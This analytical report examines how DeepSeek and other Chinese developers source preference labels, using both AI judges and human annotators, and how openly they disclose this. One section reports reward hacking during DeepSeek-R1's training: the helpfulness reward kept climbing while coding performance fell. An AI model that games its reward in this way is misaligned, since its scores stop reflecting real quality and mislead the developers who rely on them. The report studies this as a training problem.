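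The team write only that "we construct" this data. AI labels, or human labels with reasons added by a model, seem more likely than people making the choices and writing the reasons themselves, because writing a justification for every example is slow and a model can produce one in seconds. The team don't confirm either method, and they don't publish the criteria or the number of examples.

The later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports building on the V3 pipeline and using "a similar distribution of preference pairs and training prompts". For R1, DeepSeek-V3 itself judged the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model. This hints that a model may also have labelled the pairs for DeepSeek-V3, but doesn't establish it, because a similar distribution could mean only a similar mix of subjects.

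### DeepSeek-V3 as its own judge

The V3 report identifies only one source of open-ended feedback, DeepSeek-V3 itself. For questions whose answers no rule can check, the team had the model evaluate responses and combined its evaluations by voting. They describe this as an application of constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model judges responses by written principles. The votes are AI labels, and people influence them mainly by choosing the principles and training the judge.

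In the simplest version of voting, the judge compares the same two responses several times, and the response it chooses most often wins. Its verdicts can differ because it picks each word partly at random. The report doesn't specify whether the votes in training chose between responses or scored them one at a time, or whether the results became training data for the reward model or were used directly in reinforcement learning. It also doesn't identify which version of DeepSeek-V3 did the judging while the final one was still in training.

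The team tested DeepSeek-V3 as a judge on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the response that the benchmark marks as better. The results are from December 2024 and compare DeepSeek-V3 with other models from that year.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 96.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
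| DeepSeek-V3, alone | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, six votes | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 beat Claude only when six of its verdicts were combined by vote, and the team reports no voting results for Claude or GPT-4o. In the fairer comparison, with one verdict each, Claude won by 1.7 points. Some specialised reward models, including Qwen's 72B model, did better still.

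Voting raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy only slightly, to 89.6%. If a judge were right 87% of the time and its errors were independent across votes, a majority of six, with ties broken at random, would be right about 98% of the time. Most of DeepSeek-V3's errors must therefore recur when it judges the same pair again. Voting removes some of the randomness but leaves any consistent bias, such as one toward a certain style. Accuracy improved most in the reasoning category, by 4.9 points, and did not improve in the easy chat category.

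More votes from one model therefore can't replace a second opinion. Six annotators may share some biases, but they have different knowledge and tastes. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report doesn't compare the model's votes with those of annotators on any prompts.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report claims that self-feedback considerably improved the model in "subjective evaluations", but it includes no run without self-feedback. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5 on Arena-Hard and 70.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 76.2 and 50.5 for DeepSeek-V2.5. DeepSeek also changed the base model, the SFT data and the reward model between the two versions, so these gains don't isolate the effect of self-feedback. GPT-4 Turbo, rather than people, judged both benchmarks.

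### Human annotators who checked answers

The only work the DeepSeek-V3 report attributes to human annotators is on SFT data. The SFT dataset has 1.5 million examples. For mathematics, competitive programming and logic puzzles, the team started from responses by an internal version of DeepSeek-R1. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the responses and human annotators verified their accuracy.

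This check doesn't produce a preference, since two wedding speeches may both pass with no record of which was better. DeepSeek could have made preference pairs by matching approved responses with rejected ones, but the team don't mention doing so.

The 1.5 million figure covers both kinds of data, so it doesn't measure human work either. The team don't say what share annotators checked, how many they rejected or what instructions they followed. "Accuracy and correctness" is also an odd standard for role-play and creative writing, where a response can be correct but dull. The annotators may have had a fuller guideline that the report doesn't reproduce.

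### The names under "Data Annotation"

DeepSeek's most specific disclosure about annotators is in its contributor lists. Zegart and Johnston (2025) compared these lists across five of the company's papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. The counts below for the first two reports come from their analysis, and readers can check those for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 against the lists.

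| Report | People listed for data annotation | How DeepSeek credits them |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek LLM*, January 2024 | 36 | As a team, but not as authors |
| *DeepSeek-V2*, May 2024 | 32 | As contributors with that role |
| *DeepSeek-V3*, December 2024 | 31 | As contributors with that role |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | No such category | All 31 names from the V3 list appear as general contributors |

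The figures for V2 and V3 include one person, Yanhong Xu, whom DeepSeek also lists under research and engineering. Zegart and Johnston count people with both roles separately, so their totals for annotation alone are 31 and 30. Their "Key Team" of 31 people who contributed to all five papers is a different group from the 31 V2 annotators, and Xu is its only member with an annotation role.

The lists are good evidence that DeepSeek had an in-house group of annotators. The V3 report marks people who have "departed from our team" with an asterisk, and none of the 31 annotation names has one, which implies that they were all still on the team. DeepSeek also lists the annotators next to its engineers and business staff, where one wouldn't expect an outside vendor's workers.

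From V2 to V3, the annotation list shrank by one person, while the research and engineering list grew by about 40%, from 107 people to 150. DeepSeek may have relied more on AI labels as it grew, or it may have sent extra work to people outside the company, but the lists aren't enough to tell which.

They also don't connect any of the 31 people to preference labels. "Data annotation" could include checking SFT responses, the one task that the V3 report describes, or sorting web pages, writing test questions or solving mathematics problems. It's unclear whether any of the group compared responses for the helpfulness reward model. The R1 report drops the category but adds that two of its core contributors jointly led data labelling for the whole project. The V3 report had listed both under research and engineering, so researchers seem to have directed the work, at least by the time of R1. The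 R1 report doesn't describe how the two divided the work.

The annotators' training and languages are equally unclear. Zegart and Johnston examined the careers of more than 200 DeepSeek contributors through a catalogue of academic publications, but they don't report results for annotators separately. Such a catalogue is also a poor source on people who may never have published, and matching by name is risky when many of the names are common. Some entries look doubtful, such as those that list contributors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and other American medical institutions.

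### Whether there is a larger workforce

In *The Human Cost of DeepSeek*, a policy memo from a research group that studies digital labour, Casilli, Le Bonniec and Posada (2025) found 31 to 32 people credited as data annotators in DeepSeek's papers. They suspect that these people may coordinate much larger teams of low-paid workers in smaller Chinese cities.

The idea has some indirect support. Casilli and colleagues describe a large Chinese annotation industry in which specialised companies recruit workers for technology firms, often with support from local government. Western developers have also relied on outsourced labour that they rarely discussed in public. But the memo contains no contract, vendor, worker or document that links such a workforce to DeepSeek. It states that "nothing is certain" and reports great difficulty in getting information about people who annotate for Chinese companies.

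Part of their argument is also weak. They treat the lists as a claim by DeepSeek to have had only 32 annotators, but a list of credited contributors need not include everyone who worked on the data. They also doubt that such a small team could have supported so large a model, but the number of parameters has little to do with the number of preference labels, and OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If 31 people each made 50 comparisons a day, they could match ChatGLM's 221,866 comparisons in 143 working days. DeepSeek may still have used undisclosed annotators, but preference training alone wouldn't have required them.

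The DeepSeek-V3 report puts the model's training cost at $5.576 million, of which post-training accounts for $10,000. The team calculated these amounts by multiplying GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, so they exclude wages and would be the same whether DeepSeek spent nothing on annotators or several million dollars.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the university's December 2025 index of AI developers, found the same gaps a year after V3. It gives the company zero for disclosing its sources of new human-generated data, the instructions it gives to the people who produce that data, and their pay, location and protections. The index's sample answer that would earn the point for sources lists an internal annotation team and a named outside vendor. DeepSeek's contributor lists suggest that it has an internal team, but the company hasn't confirmed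 whether it also uses an outside vendor.

### What former employees and job notices add

Silicon UK, citing the *South China Morning Post*, describes a group of "data omniscients" at DeepSeek who bring together knowledge of history, culture, literature and science for training. One former employee said they typically have backgrounds in literature and social sciences. Another credited graduates in Chinese language and literature with improving the model's Chinese by carefully selecting training data. These accounts describe choosing and organising data and don't mention comparing responses, though people with this background would be well suited to judging prose.

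Job ads from 2025 are more specific about pay and qualifications. Hannah Wang's *DeepSeek job ads call for interns to label medical data* reported that ads on the recruitment site Boss Zhipin offered interns in Beijing 500 yuan (about $70) a day. Applicants needed a medical background, experience with language models and the ability to write Python and prompts. The roles didn't appear on DeepSeek's official WeChat hiring channel, and the company didn't immediately respond to the newspaper. If the ads were genuine, DeepSeek wanted specialists for at least some of its labelling. The labels were for diagnostic tools and could have been diagnoses, corrections or ratings.

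DeepSeek's more recent recruitment has moved towards agents. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 openings in March, including one for an "Agent Data Evaluation Expert". Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* lists "model data strategy" among seven categories in a separate hiring round for Beijing and Hangzhou. Both listings suggest that DeepSeek still wants people to work on its data, but the work could be comparing responses, designing automatic tests or managing an outside supplier.

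## DeepSeek-R1 and later: preference labels made by models

DeepSeek's main reports from 2024 don't explain how anyone chose the better of two responses. In the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, another model makes that choice. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a six-page article about it that September. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* has a long supplement that includes the labelling model's full instructions. It also contains safety scores that the team recorded in April 2025, so at least part of it is newer than the January version.

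### How DeepSeek-V3 labelled 66,000 pairs

The team started with requests that don't need extended reasoning, taken from public datasets and from users who had explicitly agreed to share their data to improve the model. Each request came with two candidate responses written by models, though the paper doesn't specify which ones.

DeepSeek-V3 then compared the two responses, using a prompt in the format of the Arena-Hard benchmark. The judge must first write its own answer, then compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. It then considers whether each response is helpful, relevant and concise, whether it is creative where that matters, and whether it omits anything important. If a request is ambiguous, asking for clarification counts as more helpful than guessing. The judge ends with one of five verdicts, ranging from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly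 better".

Judge models can favour a response because of its position, so the team had each pair judged four times and randomly chose which response to call A each time. They averaged the four results and kept the pair only if the score difference was greater than 1. The paper doesn't give the points for each verdict, but a natural scale would be 2 for "significantly better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a tie, with negative values when the other response wins.

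Suppose a user asks for a note to a neighbour whose parcel came to the wrong door. Response X tells the neighbour when to collect the parcel, and response Y is friendly but leaves out the time. The four judgements might be as follows.

| Judgement | X appears as | Verdict | Points for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A is significantly better | 2 |
| 2 | B | B is slightly better | 1 |
| 3 | B | B is slightly better | 1 |
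| 4 | A | A is slightly better | 1 |

The average is 1.25, so the pair stays in the dataset with X as the preferred response. If the fourth verdict had been a tie, the average would have been exactly 1 and the team would have discarded the pair. A pair needs at least one verdict of "significantly better" to pass, because four verdicts of "slightly better" for the same response would not be enough.

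The filter therefore favours pairs with obvious differences. This makes the labels more consistent but leaves the reward model few close comparisons to train on, and these are common in reinforcement learning because one model writes all the responses. Randomising positions also doesn't fully remove position bias. If the team drew the position independently each time, a response would stay in the same position for all four judgements in one pair out of eight. Averaging, like the voting in DeepSeek-V3's training, can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

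To limit length bias, the team kept the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the whole dataset. This is a looser control than ChatGLM's balancing within buckets, because opposite biases among pairs with large and small length differences can cancel out.

The finished dataset has 66,000 pairs, a little under a third of the number of comparisons in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the team discarded. The retained pairs alone required 264,000 judgements. Getting that many from human annotators would cost at least $264,000, at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label.

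People may still have influenced these AI labels indirectly, since DeepSeek-V3 was itself trained on preference data. DeepSeek has not disclosed the source of most of that data, so the extent of any human influence is unknown.

### From the labels to R1's answers

The helpfulness reward model uses R1's architecture with an added layer that outputs a score. The team trained it with the pairwise loss for one pass through the data, about 258 updates with a batch size of 256. It scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, so that training for helpfulness interferes less with how R1 reasons.

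In the last stage of training, which used this reward model, R1's Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 and its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 62.1 to 87.6. The Arena-Hard gain calls for some caution. DeepSeek-V3 produced the training labels and GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark answers, but the labelling prompt used Arena-Hard's own format, so the team had in effect trained R1 towards the benchmark's criteria.

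Votes on Chatbot Arena provide some independent evidence that people liked the model. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model. However, those votes reflect everything that went into R1, so they don't show how much the 66,000 pairs contributed.

### Safety labels from an unnamed source

For safety, the team collected 106,000 prompts and had models respond to them. Each response is labeled "safe" or "unsafe" according to guidelines written in advance. The paper doesn't identify who or what chose the labels.

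The source of these labels is not disclosed, and the available hints don't settle whether models or people produced them. The team used models for similar work elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3 reviews suspicious conversations in DeepSeek's own chat service against 11 written safety standards, and GPT-4o classified responses in the team's internal safety test. But DeepSeek also had annotators on its staff, and marking responses as safe or unsafe would be a natural job for them.

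The guidelines are also missing. The supplement reproduces the chat service's 11 standards, which cover topics including illegal activity, privacy and medical advice, but the team don't say that the training labels followed them. They also don't report how many responses each prompt had or what share were unsafe.

The team trained the safety reward model pointwise, on one response at a time. The paper gives no formula, but the standard loss for a response with score $r$ is

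$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(r) & \text{if the label is "safe"} \\ -\log \sigma(-r) & \text{if the label is "unsafe"} \end{cases}$$

A score of 2 implies an 88% chance that the response is safe. The loss is 0.13 if the label is "safe" and 2.13 if it is "unsafe". Unlike in pairwise training, the scores have a natural zero, which corresponds to a 50% chance that the response is safe.

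Pointwise labels suit safety because two responses to the same request can both be unacceptable. If both explain how to make a weapon, a pairwise label still has to mark one as better, while pointwise labels can mark both as unsafe. GRPO partly undoes this benefit because it subtracts the group's average from every score. If all 16 responses to a prompt are unsafe, the least unsafe one still gets a positive advantage from the safety reward, and training makes it more likely.

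The supplement contradicts this account at one point, where it describes both reward models as trained on "ranked responses". That would mean the safety data also consisted of comparisons. The description of safe and unsafe labels is probably the correct one, because it is more detailed and explicitly contrasts the two methods.

R1 also handles conflicts between helpfulness and safety differently from DeepSeek-V2, which used a weighted sum of the two rewards. For R1, the team assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and only the corresponding reward model scored the response. The assignment therefore determines which quality R1 is rewarded for. A question about how much of a medicine is dangerous could belong in either dataset, and the paper doesn't explain how the team decided where to put each prompt.

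### When the helpfulness reward stopped helping

The team observed reward hacking with the helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. They attribute such behaviour to systematic errors in the reward model, which can lead a chat model away from what people want.

The Codeforces result supports only part of this explanation. It shows that the reward had become a poor guide to the model's general ability. Showing that the responses had also moved away from human preferences would have required people to compare earlier and later responses, and the team reports no such test. It is also unclear whether the errors came from DeepSeek-V3's labels, the reward model's imperfect learning of those labels, or both. A reward model trained on human comparisons can fail in the same way.

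As a remedy, the team added general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. R1's Codeforces rating still rose during that stage, from 1746 to 2029, so the damage was apparently avoidable. For mathematics, code and logic, the team used rule-based rewards instead, because they had found learned reward models too easy to exploit in long training runs.

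DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, to discourage it from mixing English and Chinese. This reward involves no labels, but the team write that it "aligns with human preferences" because it makes the text easier to read. It slightly lowered performance in a test on a smaller model.

### Where people worked on R1

Human annotators in the R1 paper worked on examples for the model to imitate. The first examples came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its reasoning was often hard to read, so annotators rewrote some of it in a more natural, conversational style. The team then had a language model rewrite more reasoning, using the annotators' versions as examples, and asked people to check the results. The finished set contained thousands of examples.

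Annotators also checked examples for writing, factual questions and similar tasks. For some of these, DeepSeek-V3 had added reasoning before the answer, and annotators verified that the output was accurate. This part of the SFT data has about 200,000 examples, but the paper doesn't report how many the annotators checked.

Neither job required choosing between two responses, so neither produced a preference label. This division of labour was partly deliberate. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, the team used human annotation to create supervised examples, which a model can't exploit to get a high score, and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

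### A reward model that writes its own criteria

R1's helpfulness reward model outputs a number without an explanation. In April 2025, DeepSeek researchers described an alternative, DeepSeek-GRM, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. This generative reward model writes principles for judging a response, uses them to critique the response and then gives it a score. Because it scores each response separately, it can handle one response, a pair or a longer list.

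If a user asks for an email declining a wedding invitation, the model might write that a good reply should be warm and give a clear answer. On a second attempt it might emphasise brevity and tact, and give a different score. The researchers sample several sets of principles and critiques in parallel and combine the scores by voting. They also train a second reward model to improve on simple voting. With this extra computation, their 27-billion-parameter version, built on Google's Gemma 2, outperformed much larger models in their tests.

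A generative reward model replaces the annotation guideline, since it can produce new criteria for every response. To train it, developers still need a standard for deciding which of its judgments are right, and human comparisons can serve as that standard. The model can therefore depend on human labels as much as an ordinary reward model does.

### Rubrics for each prompt in DeepSeek-V3.2

By December 2025, DeepSeek was using a generative reward model to train its main chat model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that combines reasoning, agent tasks and "human alignment". The main reward for reasoning and agent tasks is rule-based. For general tasks, a generative reward model evaluates each response against rubrics specific to the prompt.

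For example, a user might ask for a short letter requesting a partial refund from a hotel after a noisy night. A rubric might require the date of the stay, a description of the noise, a request for part of the money and a polite tone. The reward model would check the letter against each point. This is easier to inspect than a single score for overall quality, but the result depends heavily on how the rubric is written. A dull letter that meets all four requirements could score higher than a better one that omits something the hotel wouldn't miss.

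The team also used rubrics when training the model to search the web. Most questions had answers that could be checked, but the team added requests from their existing helpfulness data for which a search would be useful. They wrote detailed rubrics covering several aspects of quality, and a generative reward model used them to score the responses. The search dataset has 50,275 tasks in total, but the team did not report how many were scored with rubrics.

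The V3.2 report doesn't disclose whether people or models wrote the rubrics, or what the team used to train the reward model. Its account of this training mentions no human preference labels, annotators or number of labelled responses. Some of the data may date from earlier models, since the team reused existing helpfulness prompts, but they could have reused the prompts without their labels.

A change to GRPO in V3.2 makes the model's judgements somewhat safer to use. It still subtracts the group's average score but no longer divides by the standard deviation. If a noisy judge gives four equally good responses scores of 1.3, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9, their advantages are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2, instead of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

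DeepSeek used human preferences to test the model's new attention mechanism. It described direct human assessments as "inherently susceptible to bias" and instead compared Chatbot Arena ratings as an indirect measure. Those ratings also come from people's choices, although the voters don't work for the company.

### DeepSeek-V4 and its "minimal" human annotations

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a preview of two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, is more explicit about replacing human labels. The team write that tasks that are hard to check traditionally require extensive human annotation to train a reward model that outputs a single score. Instead of using such reward models, they now collect prompts with rubrics and have a generative reward model evaluate the responses.

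In V4, the model that writes the responses is also the generative reward model. Reinforcement learning trains it in both roles together, and the team argue that its reasoning ability makes its scores more robust. An obvious risk is that the model may favor a certain style and so both write in it and reward it, whereas a separate judge might score it lower. The report does not compare the two setups, so it is unclear how serious this risk is.

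The same passage contains DeepSeek's clearest reference to human labels for a reward model. The team say the approach performs better "with only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model can generalise from them. People therefore contributed to training V4's judge, but the annotations could be comparisons, scores, corrected verdicts or rubrics, and only comparisons would be preference labels in the usual sense. The team don't give the number of annotations or describe the annotators or their instructions.

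Whatever these annotations were, they affect the released model indirectly, through specialist models. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. The final model then learns from more than ten of these specialists by writing its own responses and matching the probabilities the specialists assign to each word. This step replaces the combined reinforcement-learning stage of V3.2.

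*DeepSeek-V4* is much more specific about its human evaluation. Annotators compared V4's work with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 difficult Chinese-language office tasks from 13 industries, without knowing which model had produced it. They judged task completion, instruction following, content quality and document appearance. V4 won or tied 63% of the comparisons. The team chose human evaluators because automatic measures usually miss what makes an open-ended response good, which is also the main difficulty in using a model to judge such responses during training.

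## Which reports name annotators, guidelines and volumes

Developers tend to describe the people who evaluate a finished model more fully than the people whose judgements train it, as DeepSeek did for V4. The table below covers only training. "Not stated" means only that the report doesn't give the information.

| Report | Annotator pool | Guideline | Human-label volume | Total preference volume | Labelling format |
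|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ChatGLM-RLHF*, April 2024 | Not stated | Helpfulness and safety, explained | 221,866 comparisons | 221,866 comparisons for the reward model | Choice between two responses |
| *ChatGLM*, June 2024 | In-house and third parties, for all alignment data | Five named dimensions | Not stated | Not stated | Scores on several dimensions |
| *GLM-4.5*, August 2025 | Not stated | Three example criteria | Not stated | Not stated | Comparison of responses |
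| *GLM-5*, February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *InternLM2*, March 2024 | "Professional human annotators" | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 2.4 million pairs | Pairs |
| POLAR paper, July 2025 | "Company staff" with relevant expertise | Preference and adherence to instructions | 150,000 rankings | 150,000 rankings | Ranking of three responses |
| *Intern-S1*, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 150,000 pairs with references | Pairs with a reference |
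| *Intern-S1-Pro*, March 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Intern-S2-Preview*, August 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Qwen*, September 2023 | Not stated | Mentioned, not described | Not stated | Not stated | Scores, turned into pairs |
| *Qwen2*, July 2024 | Not stated | Mentioned, not described | Not stated | Not stated | Ranking |
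| *Qwen2.5*, December 2024 | Not stated | Six criteria, explained | Not stated | About 150,000 pairs for DPO; reward-model total not stated | Pairs |
| *Qwen3*, May 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *DeepSeek LLM*, January 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *DeepSeek-V2*, May 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Pairs or single responses |
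| *DeepSeek-V3*, December 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Preference data with reasoning |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 | None for helpfulness (AI labels); not stated for safety | Full instructions for the model judge; safety guidelines not stated | None for helpfulness; not stated for safety | 66,000 pairs and 106,000 safety prompts | Five possible verdicts on a pair; "safe" or "unsafe" |
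| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Model scores against rubrics |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | "A minimal set", no number | Not stated | Model scores against rubrics |

The table leaves out the people DeepSeek credits with data annotation, since nothing connects them to preference labels.

### Criteria are easier to find than people

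Five of the 19 reports name criteria for preference labels that people made or may have made. Only three describe the annotators, each in a few words, and none gives the number of annotators.

Developers probably find criteria easier to publish because criteria also advertise the product. Listing truthfulness and harmlessness tells customers what the model should be like, while naming an annotation vendor does not. The most complete guideline in the table is the one DeepSeek wrote for R1's helpfulness labels, which a model produced.

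Both exact counts of human labels come from papers about preference training, *ChatGLM-RLHF* and the POLAR paper, and none of the general reports on a chat model contains one. Specialised papers are therefore the better place to look, although the developer may have used different data for its next flagship model.

Later reports are not always more informative. Those from Zhipu and Qwen contain no equivalent of Zhipu's earlier count or Qwen2.5's six criteria, and most of what DeepSeek added for R1 concerns model-generated labels. Outside China, Meta documented its annotation for Llama 2 at length but released no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025).

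### What a large total can hide

Llama 2 is a useful standard for reporting volumes. Meta divided its 1,418,091 comparisons into 14 batches, the first with 5,561 comparisons and the last with 249,356. The last batch was larger than ChatGLM's whole dataset. Meta also listed the public datasets it added, which brought the total to about 2.9 million comparisons, so a little under half came from Meta's own annotators.

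InternLM2's 2.4 million pairs look similar in scale, but they combine human and AI labels in unknown proportions, and the human share of such a mixture can be small. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese preference dataset with 37,618 comparisons by people and 332,370 by GPT-4o, so people made about 10% of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million pairs. Annotators worked only in the first stage, which produced about 1 million pairs, so they can have checked at most 4% of the data. Neither figure indicates InternLM2's human share, but both show that a report needs only a few numbers to disclose one.

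### What Chinese rules require

Chinese developers must keep some of the information missing from their reports. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 8, providers that use manual annotation during development must write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, assess the quality of the work, check samples for accuracy, and train and supervise their annotators.

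Article 8 doesn't require the provider to publish any of this. Under Article 19, regulators who inspect a service can ask the provider to explain its annotation rules and the source, scale and types of its training data. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. A national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, added more detailed security requirements for annotation rules, annotators and verification from November 2025. It is a recommended standard, so it doesn't by itself require anyone to publish anything.

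These rules affect how to interpret the guideline column. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek all offer chat services to the public in China, so each should have written rules for any manual annotation it has done since August 2023. Where their reports give no guideline, annotators are much more likely to have had an unpublished one than none at all. The Measures help less with the other columns because they set no minimum number of annotators or labels, and a developer can comply while taking all its preference labels from a model.

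### How the Transparency Index scored Alibaba and DeepSeek

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and included Chinese developers for the first time. Three indicators cover where human-produced training data comes from, what instructions the people producing it get and how they are treated. These indicators aren't specific to preference labels, so a company could earn the points by describing people who write SFT examples.

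Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't submit reports about themselves, so the team searched their public documents, and a Chinese-speaking author covered the material in Chinese. Two people scored each indicator, and the companies could respond before the scores became final. DeepSeek got zero on all three data-labour indicators, according to the index's separate report on the company. The team assessed Alibaba on Qwen3. The Qwen3 report contains nothing that would clearly earn any of the three points, but the team also searched websites, model cards and code repositories.

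*Do know about the AI transparency index?*, a post on DEV Community, gives overall scores of 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba. These scores are consistent with the average of 30 that Wan and colleagues report for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta together. The average for all 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the drop is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team had made some of the others stricter.

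The index has no information on ChatGLM or InternLM. Zhipu, which develops ChatGLM, didn't respond to the team's invitation and has no score. The index covers only companies, which would rule out Shanghai AI Laboratory, the developer of InternLM.

For the 2024 edition, several companies said they had used no human labour to create training data. A similar statement about preference labels would settle what remains open about GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

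### What instructions and tools add to a label

These omissions would matter less if all human labels were equally useful. In July 2025, the Skywork team tested whether they are. They had the same annotators label three sets of preference pairs, with more help each time, and measured how much each set improved a reward model's average benchmark score.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
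|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, before the new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with attributes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the attributes. They cover the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, and what users would want in a good response. The guideline is specific to the pair. For a request to shorten a cover letter, for example, it might put keeping the applicant's qualifications ahead of a lively style. (This example is invented.)

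Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could consult other models but had to make the decision themselves. For example, an annotator who might otherwise prefer the more confident of two accounts of a medieval battle could look up the date.

The gain from the full protocol is the most convincing. Before the experiment, the team trained reward models on the three sets, and their scores differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the sets could therefore explain the first gain of 0.4 points and most of the further 0.7 from adding attributes and guidelines, but they are unlikely to explain the 2.1 points that the rest of the protocol added.

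Even so, the annotators may not account for all 3.2 points. In a related experiment, human labelling raised the score by 2.3 points, and showing a model similar human-labelled examples before it labelled more pairs added another 0.9. These gains also total 3.2, and the team kept the rest of their method in place when they tested the annotation protocols, so the full-protocol result probably includes some gain from the model's labels. The experiments also cover only the first of eight rounds of labelling.

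Liu and colleagues call the result "human annotation", although models wrote the guidelines and helped with the checks. Another developer's report could use the same phrase for work that involved just as much help from models. The reports in the table don't disclose whether preference annotators could look things up or consult a model. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, such help may have mattered more than the guideline.

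The Skywork results also weaken the case for judging a dataset by its size. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. Yet a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only about 290,000 of the checked pairs, beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. When models did the checking alone, without human examples to guide them, the gain was only 0.1 points, though newer models might do better.

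### Human and model labels in Chinese

*CHEEMS* compares human and AI labels more directly, and does so in Chinese, the language that matters most for these four families. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a social media company, built the dataset, CheemsPreference, and a test set, CheemsBench. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on different parts of the data.

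| Training labels | CheemsBench, overall | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.647 | 0.897 |
| GPT-4o, unfiltered | 0.549 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o, balanced for length and filtered | 0.634 | 0.917 |
| Human and filtered GPT-4o | 0.657 | 0.919 |

The human labels gave better results on both tests, with about a ninth as many comparisons. The CheemsBench score is the average of two measures, accuracy on pairs and the share of prompts for which the reward model gets every comparison right. On accuracy alone, the human labels led by 85.2% to 77.8% on prompts from public datasets and by 82.3% to 74.3% on users' instructions.

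CheemsBench favours the human labels because annotators labelled the benchmark under the same protocol. A reward model trained on their judgements could score well by learning habits peculiar to those annotators. The results on RewardBench, an English benchmark from another group, suggest that such habits don't fully explain the model's score. Wen and colleagues describe the human-trained model as performing poorly on RewardBench, but it beat the one trained on unfiltered GPT-4o labels by 7.5 points and trailed only the models trained on filtered GPT-4o labels.

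The team used a reward model trained on the human comparisons to remove inconsistent GPT-4o labels, and this filtering accounts for most of the improvement in the GPT-4o data. A small set of human labels can therefore influence a much larger set of AI labels. DeepSeek describes V4's human annotations as "minimal", but they could still have had a large effect.

The team's tests of other datasets show that human labels don't guarantee a more useful dataset, even when people decide the correct answers in the test. Of the public datasets they tried, UltraFeedback, which contains scores by models, produced the best reward model. It reached 76.8% accuracy on prompts from public datasets, compared with 71.3% for HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labelled. UltraFeedback is far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human versus model labels.

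### What a full account of annotators looks like

The CHEEMS paper also reports most of the details missing from the table. Its team employed 29 professional annotators, all with bachelor's degrees, and assigned them tasks by subject expertise and past performance. Each annotator completed about 40 comparisons of three responses in an eight-hour day and could use any tools needed to check facts.

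Two annotators labelled each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed disagreements using the guideline rather than their own taste, and passed unresolved cases to more senior teams. Two further teams each checked 30% of the data. The guideline asked annotators to score responses first, compare those with equal scores, and then rank all the responses.

These details allow an estimate of the work involved. The human part of the training data has 3,260 prompts. At five three-way comparisons per prompt, the team would need about 14 working days for one pass, or 28 if two people made every comparison. No such estimate is possible for GLM-4.5 or Qwen3.

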